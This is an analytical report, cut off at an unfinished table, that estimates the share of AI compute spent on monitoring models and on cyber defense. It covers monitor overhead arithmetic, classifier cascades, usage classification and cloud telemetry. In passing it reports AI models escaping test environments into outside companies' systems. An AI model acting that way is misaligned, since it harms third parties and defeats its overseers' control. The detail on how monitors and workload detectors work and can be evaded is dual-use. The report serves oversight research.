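On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had expanded the monitoring of its own AI models, using compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Unlike Anthropic's 6 percent, this figure covers only inference. Converting it to a share of OpenAI's total inference requires knowing what fraction of that inference is monitored, which OpenAI did not publish.

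Two events prompted the expansion. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, according to The Next Web. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security and extended the monitoring.

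Until then, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as large reinforcement learning runs and its employees' use of frontier models. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. (Tools let a model do more than write text, such as run code.) Since August 7, the rules have also covered all other inference in which Astra uses tools.

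The 20 percent is best read as a figure for OpenAI's internal inference in August. The rule about "all inference of Astra with tools" became ambiguous when OpenAI released Astra to customers in early September, because read literally it would then include a customer's coding agent. But an OpenAI spokesperson had told The Register, as The Next Web reports, that the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

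Monitoring slows OpenAI's research by using some of its compute. If OpenAI had a fixed number of chips and monitored all its R&D compute at this overhead, a sixth of that compute would go to the monitors. In the model of software progress that Tadepalli uses, losing a sixth of R&D compute slows progress by about 8 percent. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because much of the R&D compute isn't used for monitored inference.

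### From an overhead to a share

Call the inference a company would run without any monitors 1 unit. If monitors cover a fraction m of it, and monitoring costs r times as much compute as the work it covers, the monitors use mr units. The company now runs 1 + mr units of inference in total, so

monitoring's share of inference = mr / (1 + mr).

When r is 0.2, the share is 16.7 percent if the monitors cover everything and 2 percent if they cover a tenth. OpenAI cautions that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, so the table also includes a lower and a higher value.

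| Inference that monitors cover | Share at 10% overhead | Share at 20% overhead | Share at 40% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 28.6% |

For small values, the share is close to m times r, so a factor-of-two error in coverage (m) matters as much as one in cost (r). OpenAI estimated r but not m.

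Press coverage sometimes confused monitoring overhead with monitoring's share of total compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly reports an overhead of 20 percent relative to the monitored workloads, but its next sentence describes this as "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring other models. Even if OpenAI monitored all its other inference, a 20 percent overhead would make monitoring only a sixth of the total.

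Monitoring takes a smaller share of a whole cluster's compute than of its inference, because clusters also do training. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 70 units of compute to generate attempts, which is inference, and 30 to adjust the model's parameters. Monitoring at 20 percent of the inference adds 14 units, or about 12 percent of the new total of 114, even though the monitors cover every attempt. Multiplying monitoring's share of inference by the fraction of compute that goes to inference gives its share of all compute. If that fraction were 60 percent and monitors covered a tenth of the inference at the same 20 percent rate, monitoring would take about 1.2 percent of the company's compute.

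Because overhead varies between workloads, a company's overall overhead can also change while its monitors stay the same. For example, a company might monitor 90 units of simple work at an overhead of 10 percent and 10 units of complicated work at 110 percent. The monitors would use 9 plus 11 units, an overall overhead of 20 percent. If the mix shifted to 70 units of simple work and 30 of complicated work, the overall overhead would rise to 40 percent. A company that reports a single overhead figure every quarter would need to report its mix of work too.

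### The cost of screening customers' requests

Anthropic has published figures for another kind of monitoring, the safeguard classifiers that screen customers' conversations. Sharma and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference, based on a random sample of Claude.ai queries and estimated costs for each token the models read or wrote. An earlier prototype had a higher compute overhead, which Anthropic described as high. The estimate is plausible, since a post on Anthropic's alignment blog puts the cost of using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to filter a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 25 percent.

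The overhead of roughly 1 percent that Anthropic reported a year later is an estimate for the traffic of one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The same monitor adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. A filter that costs 5 cents to run adds 25 percent to a job costing 20 cents but only 5 percent to a job costing a dollar. In this case, though, the newest monitor needs only 3.5 percent of the compute of the first. That would cut the first version's overhead of 23.7 percent to about 0.8 percent, close to the published figure.

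Cunningham and colleagues trace where the savings came from. They started from a classifier that reads a customer's request and the model's answer together. Replacing it with a newer one that also ran more efficiently cut the cost to a third, before they changed which conversations it read. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which costs about a third as much and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. Compared with running the larger classifier on everything, the cost of the pair is

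1/3 + (1/10 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77 percent, so it was the obvious part to replace. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe and combined another probe with the second classifier, which reduced the total by a further factor of eight.

The same arithmetic helps explain why OpenAI's monitoring uses so much more compute. OpenAI also starts with lightweight detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. If the detectors use almost no compute, the overhead is roughly the fraction of work passed on, multiplied by the ratio of the compute used to investigate that work to the compute used to do it.

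Anthropic's probe passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, so an overhead of 1 percent implies that the second stage uses about 18 percent as much compute as the conversations it reads. At that rate, OpenAI could investigate all its traffic and keep the overhead below 20 percent. OpenAI's investigators are probably larger models, or they read the same material several times. Their task is also harder, because Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI's investigators check for data theft, unauthorized access, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, which may show up only over many steps.

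OpenAI's 20 percent was also an estimate for a system only weeks old. Anthropic's first classifiers started in the same range, and later ones needed about a twentieth as much compute relative to the models they guarded. If OpenAI achieved a similar reduction at full coverage, monitoring's share of its inference would fall from 16.7 percent to about 1 percent, and readers who saw only that share might think OpenAI had abandoned monitoring. Publishing the coverage alongside the share would prevent that misreading, as would publishing a test of the monitors, such as the percentage of planted cases of misbehavior they catch.

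Anthropic has since added a method that may use so little compute that it doesn't show up in the records. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude, after each reply, receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It answers with a few tokens, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. An ordinary classifier has to read the conversation from the beginning, but Claude has just processed it and still holds the results in memory. If a reply took 1,000 tokens and the assessment 50 (invented numbers), the assessment would add about 5 percent to what Claude writes and almost nothing to what it reads.

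On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That is good for so little compute, though the stronger classifier is an imperfect standard.

The assessment is hard to count because it runs on the same chips as the reply, and probably within the same job. Records that sort compute by job would put it under serving customers. Linear probes are hard to count for the same reason. To count this work, a company would have to log the assessment tokens separately or estimate the compute they use from the number of conversations.

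Cheaper methods also don't necessarily reduce the total. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of defense, and since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. A company may spend the savings from one monitor on running another, or on investigating the cases the new one finds.

### Counts of activity

Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI about the compute it uses to monitor its own agents. It lists agent oversight and compute allocation as separate measurements. News accounts of its September release give the oversight results only as counts, such as the billion or more agent decisions it analyzed from August and the roughly 50 transcripts a week that reached human reviewers.

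These counts help in judging how much human attention the system gets, but the system could be using almost any amount of compute. Suppose a monitor has 4 billion parameters, which means about 8 billion operations per token, and reads 2,000 tokens for each decision. A billion decisions then take 1.6 × 10^22 operations. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 11,000 hours, so 15 of them could do the work in a month. If the monitor were ten times larger and read 100,000 tokens of history for each decision, it would need 500 times as much compute, or about 7,500 chips for a month. A linear probe would need almost no compute.

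To convert a count of the monitor's decisions into compute, an outsider would need the monitor's size and the average number of tokens it reads per decision. Neither number seems especially sensitive, and Anthropic could give both as ranges. To calculate the overhead, the outsider would also need to know how much compute the monitored agents use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also gives no figure for the compute used for monitoring. After its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model seems to be trying to leave its test environment. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring, which now covers most other internal use of frontier agents. Previously, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations. These changes probably increased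 the compute Anthropic uses for monitoring. The post does report that about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was similarly vague about the amount, saying in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems. He did list the two uses separately, as a useful account would.

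### OpenAI's record of where its chips went

OpenAI clearly keeps records from which it could produce better figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, charts the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on different classes of models. On August 7, new restrictions forced work on Astra to move into more secure environments. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the compute as having "moved rather than stopped".

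Those percentages also show how the chips were divided. If Astra-class models had A chips and the others had B, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the allocation before the restrictions and about 11 percent a week later, while the total fell by only about 2 percent. Nobody could calculate this without records that show, week by week, which class of model each allocation was for.

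The records also seem to show what at least some of the work was for. OpenAI says in a note to the chart that most of the Astra compute shown between July 20 and August 6 was for testing safety and security improvements. That is a safety share of more than 50 percent, but only of the Astra compute in the chart, and for less than three weeks. Someone must have sorted the runs by purpose, perhaps by hand, since the restrictions had left fewer of them. OpenAI had also announced that safety and alignment workloads would be the first to move into the new environments, so it had to know which workloads those were.

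Even these runs would be hard to classify under a strict rule. Testing whether reinforcement learning works in a more secure environment makes the training safer and also lets the company resume training more capable models. Dean and Larsen would count work with both effects as capabilities research. The chart also covers only certain reinforcement learning workloads and shows allocated chips, some of which may have been idle, so it can't be used to calculate a safety share for the whole company.

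The same OpenAI publication uses a list of research activities from Epoch AI to sort the tokens used by its researchers' coding agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. An alignment experiment and an attempt to make a model better at mathematics would both go through all six, so the breakdown doesn't separate safety research from other research.

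OpenAI reports a notable increase between January and August in the tokens that agents spent on "monitoring runs". Because the phrase appears in a list of research activities, it most likely means watching experiments to see that they are working, for example by checking that a training run has not crashed. An estimate of protective inference should therefore not count these tokens as monitoring for misbehavior without further evidence.

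OpenAI could come much closer to measuring the share of its compute that goes to safety by giving each agent session a second label for its purpose. The labels would give a share of tokens, so OpenAI would also have to weight each session by the compute its model used. It already sorts these sessions by kind of work, so the extra effort should be modest. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), has sections on agent use, how that use compares with the cost of human labor, and how researchers divide their time, but none of its headings mentions safety or how OpenAI divides its compute.

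## Classifying customers' use to find cyber defense

Customers do most of the cyber defense, so an AI company that wants to measure it has to infer what they were doing from their requests to its models.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail an Anthropic system that sorts conversations with Claude by topic on a large scale, without anyone reading them. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, takes the same approach.

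### From conversations to categories

Suppose the owner of an online shop pastes in the code for its login page and asks Claude whether anyone could get in without a password. The system would process the conversation like this:

1. Claude writes a short summary, such as "check login code for security flaws", and leaves out anything private.
2. Software converts the summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups it with summaries whose numbers are close.
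3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a cutoff.
4. Claude looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and description for it.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
6. The system arranges the groups under broader headings.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate a billion would cost about $490,000, so a large AI company could afford to count its customers' security work this way.

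Broad headings are a poor way to find cyber defense. In a sample of a million Claude conversations, the heading "Web and mobile application development" held more than 10 percent, and a shop owner's security question could easily end up there. A heading that combined IT support with cybersecurity would be no better, because it would mix routine problems such as broken printers with security breaches. The narrower groups under these headings are more useful, but someone would have to pick out the security-related ones from thousands.

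The Economic Index also labels conversations in other ways. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude set questions about each transcript, such as whether it was for work, study or personal use. The June 2026 edition matches conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks, and sorts Claude's output into more than 30 types. Matching by occupation would catch some of the work of security analysts, but a programmer fixing a security hole would probably count as a programmer. Output types help even less, because a report on a break-in is labeled a document, just like a report on any other subject.

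The main chapters of the latest edition of Anthropic's Index, from June 2026, give shares for explanations (17 percent of conversations), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent), but none for security work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. With over 900 million weekly users, that is roughly one message a month for every 60 users. Only some of these messages concern cyber defense, since scams include advertisements for flats that don't exist as well as fake emails that steal passwords. OpenAI does not give the total number of messages alongside this count, so it cannot be converted into a share.

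### Why a share of conversations is not a share of compute

If 2 percent of conversations are security work and each uses ten times as many tokens as the average of the others, security takes about 17 percent of the tokens. In every 100 conversations, the 2 about security use 20 units and the other 98 use 98 units, and 20 out of 118 is 17 percent. In general, if s is the share of conversations and k is how many times more tokens each one uses,

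share of tokens = sk / (sk + 1 − s).

| Tokens per security conversation, relative to the others | 0.5% of conversations | 2% of conversations | 5% of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| The same | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 times | 1.5% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 10 times | 4.8% | 16.9% | 34.5% |
| 50 times | 20.1% | 50.5% | 72.5% |

Differences this large occur in practice. Anthropic found that, among work conversations, building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median, so an app takes at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. Security work includes both extremes, from someone asking what a firewall does to an agent searching a million lines of code.

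Estimating total compute also requires the mean number of tokens per conversation rather than the median, because a few very long scans can account for most of the tokens. If nine security conversations use 10,000 tokens each and a tenth, which scans a whole codebase, uses 10 million, the median is 10,000 tokens but the mean is about a million.

Anthropic also doesn't adjust its token counts for model size. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 54 percent of sessions run on the large Opus models, compared with 10 percent of other Claude conversations. If security conversations ran on a model that needed twice as much compute per token as the rest, the 17 percent in the example would become 29 percent.

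Anthropic already measures tokens per conversation, so if it could reliably label which conversations are security work, it could probably weight their tokens by model and add them up.

### Errors in a small category

Rare activities are harder to label reliably than common ones. Suppose 2 percent of conversations are security work, and a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of them but also mislabels 1 percent of all other conversations as security work. The measured share will be 2.8 percent, and more than a third of the conversations labeled as security work will be about something else. If the classifier mislabels 3 percent of the other conversations, the measured share will be 4.7 percent, more than twice the true figure.

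A company that knows these error rates can correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the first case this gives (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 2 percent. But measuring the error rates requires people to read some of the conversations, which Anthropic designed its system to avoid.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups ran into this difficulty. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only the resulting categories and their sizes. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people use WildChat more casually.

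Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) implies that researchers shouldn't count security work by adding up groups of conversations. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one, although about 10 percent cover several topics. If someone spends an hour building a payment page and then asks for a security check, the conversation will probably count as building a payment page. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories and an "n/a" option, because otherwise Claude will force every conversation into some category.

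The written descriptions are biased toward describing harmful use, which matters especially when looking for cyber defense. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. This helps catch misuse, but Claude could describe a group of security professionals testing their own employers' networks as hackers.

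### The same search for attack and defense

Even a careful reader with the whole conversation might not be able to tell defense from attack. Asking a model to crash a program with a malformed file is a sensible first step for someone trying to repair the program or break into it. Defenders sometimes write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an example from wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release, wrote code exploiting a flaw in the library that a criminal could have used to set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

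The purpose therefore has to come from what happened afterwards or from who the user was.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) uses all publicly disclosed software flaws to compare large US technology firms that had this access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the firms without access, those with access more than doubled their disclosures, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change.

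The unchanged number is decent evidence that the extra searching did not help attackers, and therefore that most of the compute behind it belongs under defense. A falling share is weaker evidence, because it could just mean that defenders disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The comparison is imperfect because US firms differ from Chinese and Russian ones in many ways besides access to Mythos. Public records also omit flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

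Some of the firms' searching also replaced work by independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. These researchers reported about half as many flaws in the code of firms with access and more in other firms' code. A measure of defensive compute would count all of the firms' scanning, including scans that found flaws the researchers would have found anyway.

Waiting for outcomes works less well for individual scans. Many find nothing but still use compute. Others may take months to show a result, since by convention researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the developer fixes it. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked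 Anthropic to slow down. Counting only fixed flaws as defense would have included about 1 percent of the findings.

### Proofs about software

Using AI to prove that software behaves as specified is hard to classify because it looks like mathematics. In Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, a statement about sorted lists might belong to a university exercise or to a proof that a hospital's scheduling program never drops a patient from its list. A classifier can't distinguish these from the statement alone, but with access to the whole project it could look for a specification (a description of what a particular program must do) and check whether the proof refers to it.

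AI inference is used mainly to find a proof, which may take hundreds of failed attempts. Checking the finished proof usually takes little computing power and no AI model. If a model writes 200 candidate proofs and the checker accepts one, all 200 belong in the count.

Proofs are also harder to separate from ordinary programming when a model writes a program and its proof together. The proof protects the program's users, but the tokens for the program would have been needed anyway. A reasonable rule would count only the tokens for the specification and the proof, and treat the session as mixed-purpose work when those tokens can't be separated from the program's.

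### Programs for vetted defenders

An AI company can more easily tell what a customer's work is for when it has checked who the customer is. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the usual restrictions on hacking.

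OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust. OpenAI vets and monitors users more strictly when the model is more powerful or permissive. It has let in more people than Anthropic did at first. Neowin reports that OpenAI opened an earlier security model to "thousands of developers". OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security vendors, which would also be easy to identify from billing records.

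The published amounts are in dollars. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing participants and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an additional $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits. OpenAI's plan gives no figure for credits or for how much vetted defenders use its models.

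Anthropic was willing to pay for $100 million of use through Glasswing credits, but partners may use less or buy more. At an invented price of $50 per million tokens, $100 million would buy 2 trillion tokens. Nobody has published the total amount of AI inference used for defense, so the credits' share of it is unknown. If defenders worldwide used $1 billion worth of inference in the year the partners spent the credits, Glasswing would account for 10 percent of it, or 1 percent if they used $10 billion worth.

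The programs also miss defenders who use ordinary models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and proposes fixes. Within three weeks, customers had used it with the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, without needing to join Glasswing.

A tool like this may be a better place to count defensive use than a program for vetted users, because the tool does only one kind of work, while a vetted bank can also use its access to draft a press release. Claude Security now runs scans with Mythos 5, and The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that customers receive the findings but can't prompt the model themselves. Anthropic bills the scans as ordinary token usage, so its accounts may not list them separately, but it could presumably total the tokens from its logs.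 Someone could still scan another organization's public code with bad intentions, but this is probably rare among business customers, who have given Anthropic their names and payment details.

Vetted users could also help measure a classifier's errors. With their permission, a company could run its classifier on conversations it knows are defensive and count how many the classifier labels as defensive. Glasswing partners are mostly large organizations, though, so the result might not hold for a volunteer checking a small software library.

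### What privacy protections hide

Analysts who use Anthropic Insights see only the titles, descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations. Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group by hand before passing results to the outside researchers. In each of the three studies, they edited or removed groups covering roughly 3 to 4 percent of conversations, mainly because the descriptions revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

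Security work needs this protection more than most topics. If a group's description showed that a recognizable company was looking for a flaw in a certain product, attackers would know where to look. Anthropic counts such disclosures about organizations as a harm, as it does disclosures about individuals. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified no users but linked one group to a popular open-source project. However, *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack for extracting private information from Clio's output.

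Minimum group sizes can remove a large part of a small category. Suppose 5,000 of 250,000 conversations concern security, with 3,400 in 20 groups of 170 and 1,600 in 80 groups of 20. A minimum of 50 removes the smaller groups, which cuts the visible share from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent, and a minimum of 200 removes every security group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College test. Its March 2026 Economic Index also found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai make up a shrinking share of use, which suggests that more use may be ending up in small groups.

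The minimum number of accounts also excludes some defensive use. If a company runs 3,000 scans from one account, it has done a lot of defense, but a group made up of only those scans would fall below the minimum.

Differential privacy protects people by adding enough random noise to published figures that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the odds of any result. For a count of accounts, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, the typical size is about 14 accounts, which would hardly change a count of 20,000 but could easily turn a count of 20 into 6 or 34.

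Token totals need far more noise, because the noise has to conceal the heaviest user. The usual solution is to cap how much each account can add to the total. With a cap of 10 million tokens, the noise is around 140 million tokens, and a security team that used 500 million counts as only 10 million. Raising the cap to 500 million would count that team in full, but the noise would grow to about 7 billion. That much noise would make a total for water utilities useless, though it would change a company-wide total of 2 trillion tokens by less than half a percent.

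Tamkin and colleagues decided against differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to written descriptions. A total of the tokens used for security work is only a number, so a company could publish it with differential privacy and lose little accuracy. The company would have to label every conversation and add up the tokens before dropping any small groups.

### Use that nobody classifies

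Many of the customers who do the most cyber defense are missing from the data. Tamkin and colleagues left out business customers, anyone using Claude through the API (the connection that other companies' software uses) and customers with zero data retention, a contract under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and outputs. The pilot with outside researchers also excluded business and API customers, so it would have missed every scan in Claude Security. The pilot's coding sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The June Economic Index includes API traffic, but only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic.

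Even under zero data retention, a company could measure use for cyber defense if the contract allowed it to label each request as it came in and keep only the label and the number of tokens. An auditor would have no conversation to check the label against, and a customer handling secret code might not agree even to this arrangement.

Models that customers run themselves leave a bigger gap. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a defender who runs one on their own machines sends nothing to its developer. Security teams have good reason to do this when they handle unpatched flaws or records of a break-in, so defense may well make up a larger share of this hidden use than of ordinary chats.

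Suppose a company or group of companies can classify 40 percent of the world's inference and finds that 3 percent of that portion, or 1.2 percent of the world total, goes to cyber defense. The other 60 percent could contain no cyber defense or consist entirely of it, so the world share could be anywhere from 1.2 to 61.2 percent. Assuming that defense takes between 1 and 10 percent of the hidden part narrows the range to between 1.8 and 7.2 percent, but the companies cannot test that assumption because they cannot run their classifier on the hidden conversations.

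## What cloud providers' records can show

Many businesses that run open-weight models rent chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, which bills them by the hour. The provider's records could therefore cover some of the use that AI companies cannot classify, although those records contain information about machines rather than conversations.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes which records providers keep, based on privacy policies and interviews with providers. The table follows the paper but adds model names, because the paper excludes services that offer customers a ready-made model.

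| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes, though customers can fake some of it | Who is paying |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it | Roughly how much computing the customer did |
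| Power draw | Some providers collect it | The amount of computing, and often whether it was training |
| Network traffic between machines | Some providers collect it | Whether many machines are working on one job |
| Model name and number of tokens | Only if the provider hosts the model | Which model ran, and how much text it processed |
| Code, prompts and outputs | Not normally | Usually the purpose |

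Engineers use the word telemetry for the technical records, from chip hours to network traffic. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, the bill shows only that it had 720,000 GPU-hours available. If telemetry shows that the chips were busy 40 percent of the time, the customer used about 288,000. The difference could be large for cyber defense, since a system that must react to an attack within seconds may leave its chips idle for most of the day.

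How much a provider can see depends on what the customer rents. When a customer rents a whole machine and manages all its software, the provider still controls the network but may not know how busy each chip is. A provider that hosts the model knows which model answered each request, which helps identify monitoring if the model has only one use. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is designed to screen conversations for unsafe content, so nearly all its use is monitoring. But the provider can't tell from a general-purpose model's name whether a customer is using it as a monitor.

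### Telling training from inference

Researchers began sorting jobs by their telemetry to help data centers run more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released records of 3,430 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT and asked others to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job used. The data covered about a minute of each job and came from seven sensors on each chip, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The team's best program was right 93 percent of the time when given a minute from the middle of a job. The best result for the first minute was 83 percent, perhaps because many jobs start by loading data in similar ways. Every job was a training run, so the challenge tested whether a program could recognise a network's design, not what anyone would use the network for.

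Research from 2026 distinguishes training from inference, mainly so that regulators could detect secret training. Inference uses only a forward pass, in which the model computes its output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An update then changes the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update was the easiest part to recognise because it causes a short, deep dip in the chip's power draw.

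In one study, researchers clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even when the language model was new to the program. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a similar approach on the simulated power draw of a whole data center.

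Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters built into Nvidia chips once a second, so they needed no extra sensor. They did this during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their program classified work only as training or not training, and was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training. A program that had learned only from consumer chips was often right less than half the time on data center chips. Both teams found that some ways of disguising training made it considerably harder to detect.

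Providers could use a program like this to estimate how much of their computing is inference, the total needed to calculate the share of inference that goes to safety and defense. If 60 percent of a provider's GPU-hours went to inference and 40 percent to training, a program with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report would classify 58.6 percent of those hours as inference.

The error would probably be larger in practice, because the researchers ran the jobs themselves and a provider's customers use more varied software. Heim and colleagues criticized earlier experiments on the same grounds and added that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Such errors matter less for a statistic, since a provider that has measured them can correct the total.

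### The same computation for different purposes

Telemetry is much less useful for measuring the numerator, the amount of inference that goes to safety and defense. An online shop might run a language model on four rented chips as a shopping assistant, and run the same model on four more, with different instructions, to check the assistant's conversations for attempts at misuse. Both jobs are inference with the same model on the same kind of chip, but only the checking is protective.

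A more sensitive program might tell the checker from the assistant, because the checker reads whole conversations and writes one-word verdicts, while the assistant writes long replies. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that an H200 drew while a model read prompts and while it wrote text. A program trained only on recordings of writing flagged every recording of reading as unfamiliar. But protective work has no distinctive computational pattern for telemetry to reveal. Software that sorts product reviews into positive and negative, for example, also reads a lot and writes little.

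### Labels that customers supply

The provider therefore has to learn the purpose from the customer. Many customers already supply it through cost-allocation tags, which are short labels they attach to rented machines to split the monthly bill between departments. If the shop tagged the machines running its checker "trust and safety", the provider could total their GPU-hours without reading any conversations.

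Software for managing groups of AI chips also labels jobs. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* describes a program that automatically assigns each type of job to a category for building, training or deploying models. None of these categories is for safety or defense. Administrators can move a type of job to another category, but the shop's checker and assistant would still share a category if both were the same type of inference job.

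Tags have weaknesses as statistics. Customers choose their own, so "security" might mean detecting network intruders at one company and running car park cameras at another. Some customers tag nothing. One tag may cover a machine that does several jobs. If a safety classifier uses one of a machine's eight chips and the machine is tagged "production", an eighth of its GPU-hours will be missing from the protective total. And if investors or governments started to reward a high safety share, companies would have a reason to apply the safety tag too broadly.

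Telemetry can expose some false labels. In Kimpson's method, a verifier first records a chip's current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, then later looks for readings that differ from those recordings. In tests on one chip, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. When run continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

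The method's reliability depends on the original recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 stretches of declared work. Adding 18 stretches of training to them let one of the hidden training runs escape detection completely.

A provider could probably use a check like this to show that a customer who claimed to be running monitors was actually training a model. It could also show that chips with a safety tag had been idle, but not that a supposed monitor was actually a shopping assistant.

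### Judging by the customer

When customers don't label their usage, a provider can still guess how much of it is for defense from the type of customer. For example, it might count all of a security firm's GPU-hours as defense and none of a bank's. Both counts would be wrong if the security firm used 30 percent of its GPU-hours for a sales chatbot and other ordinary business, and the bank used 10 percent of its own to look for intruders on its network.

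| Customer | GPU-hours | Counted as defense | Actually defense |
|---|---|---|---|
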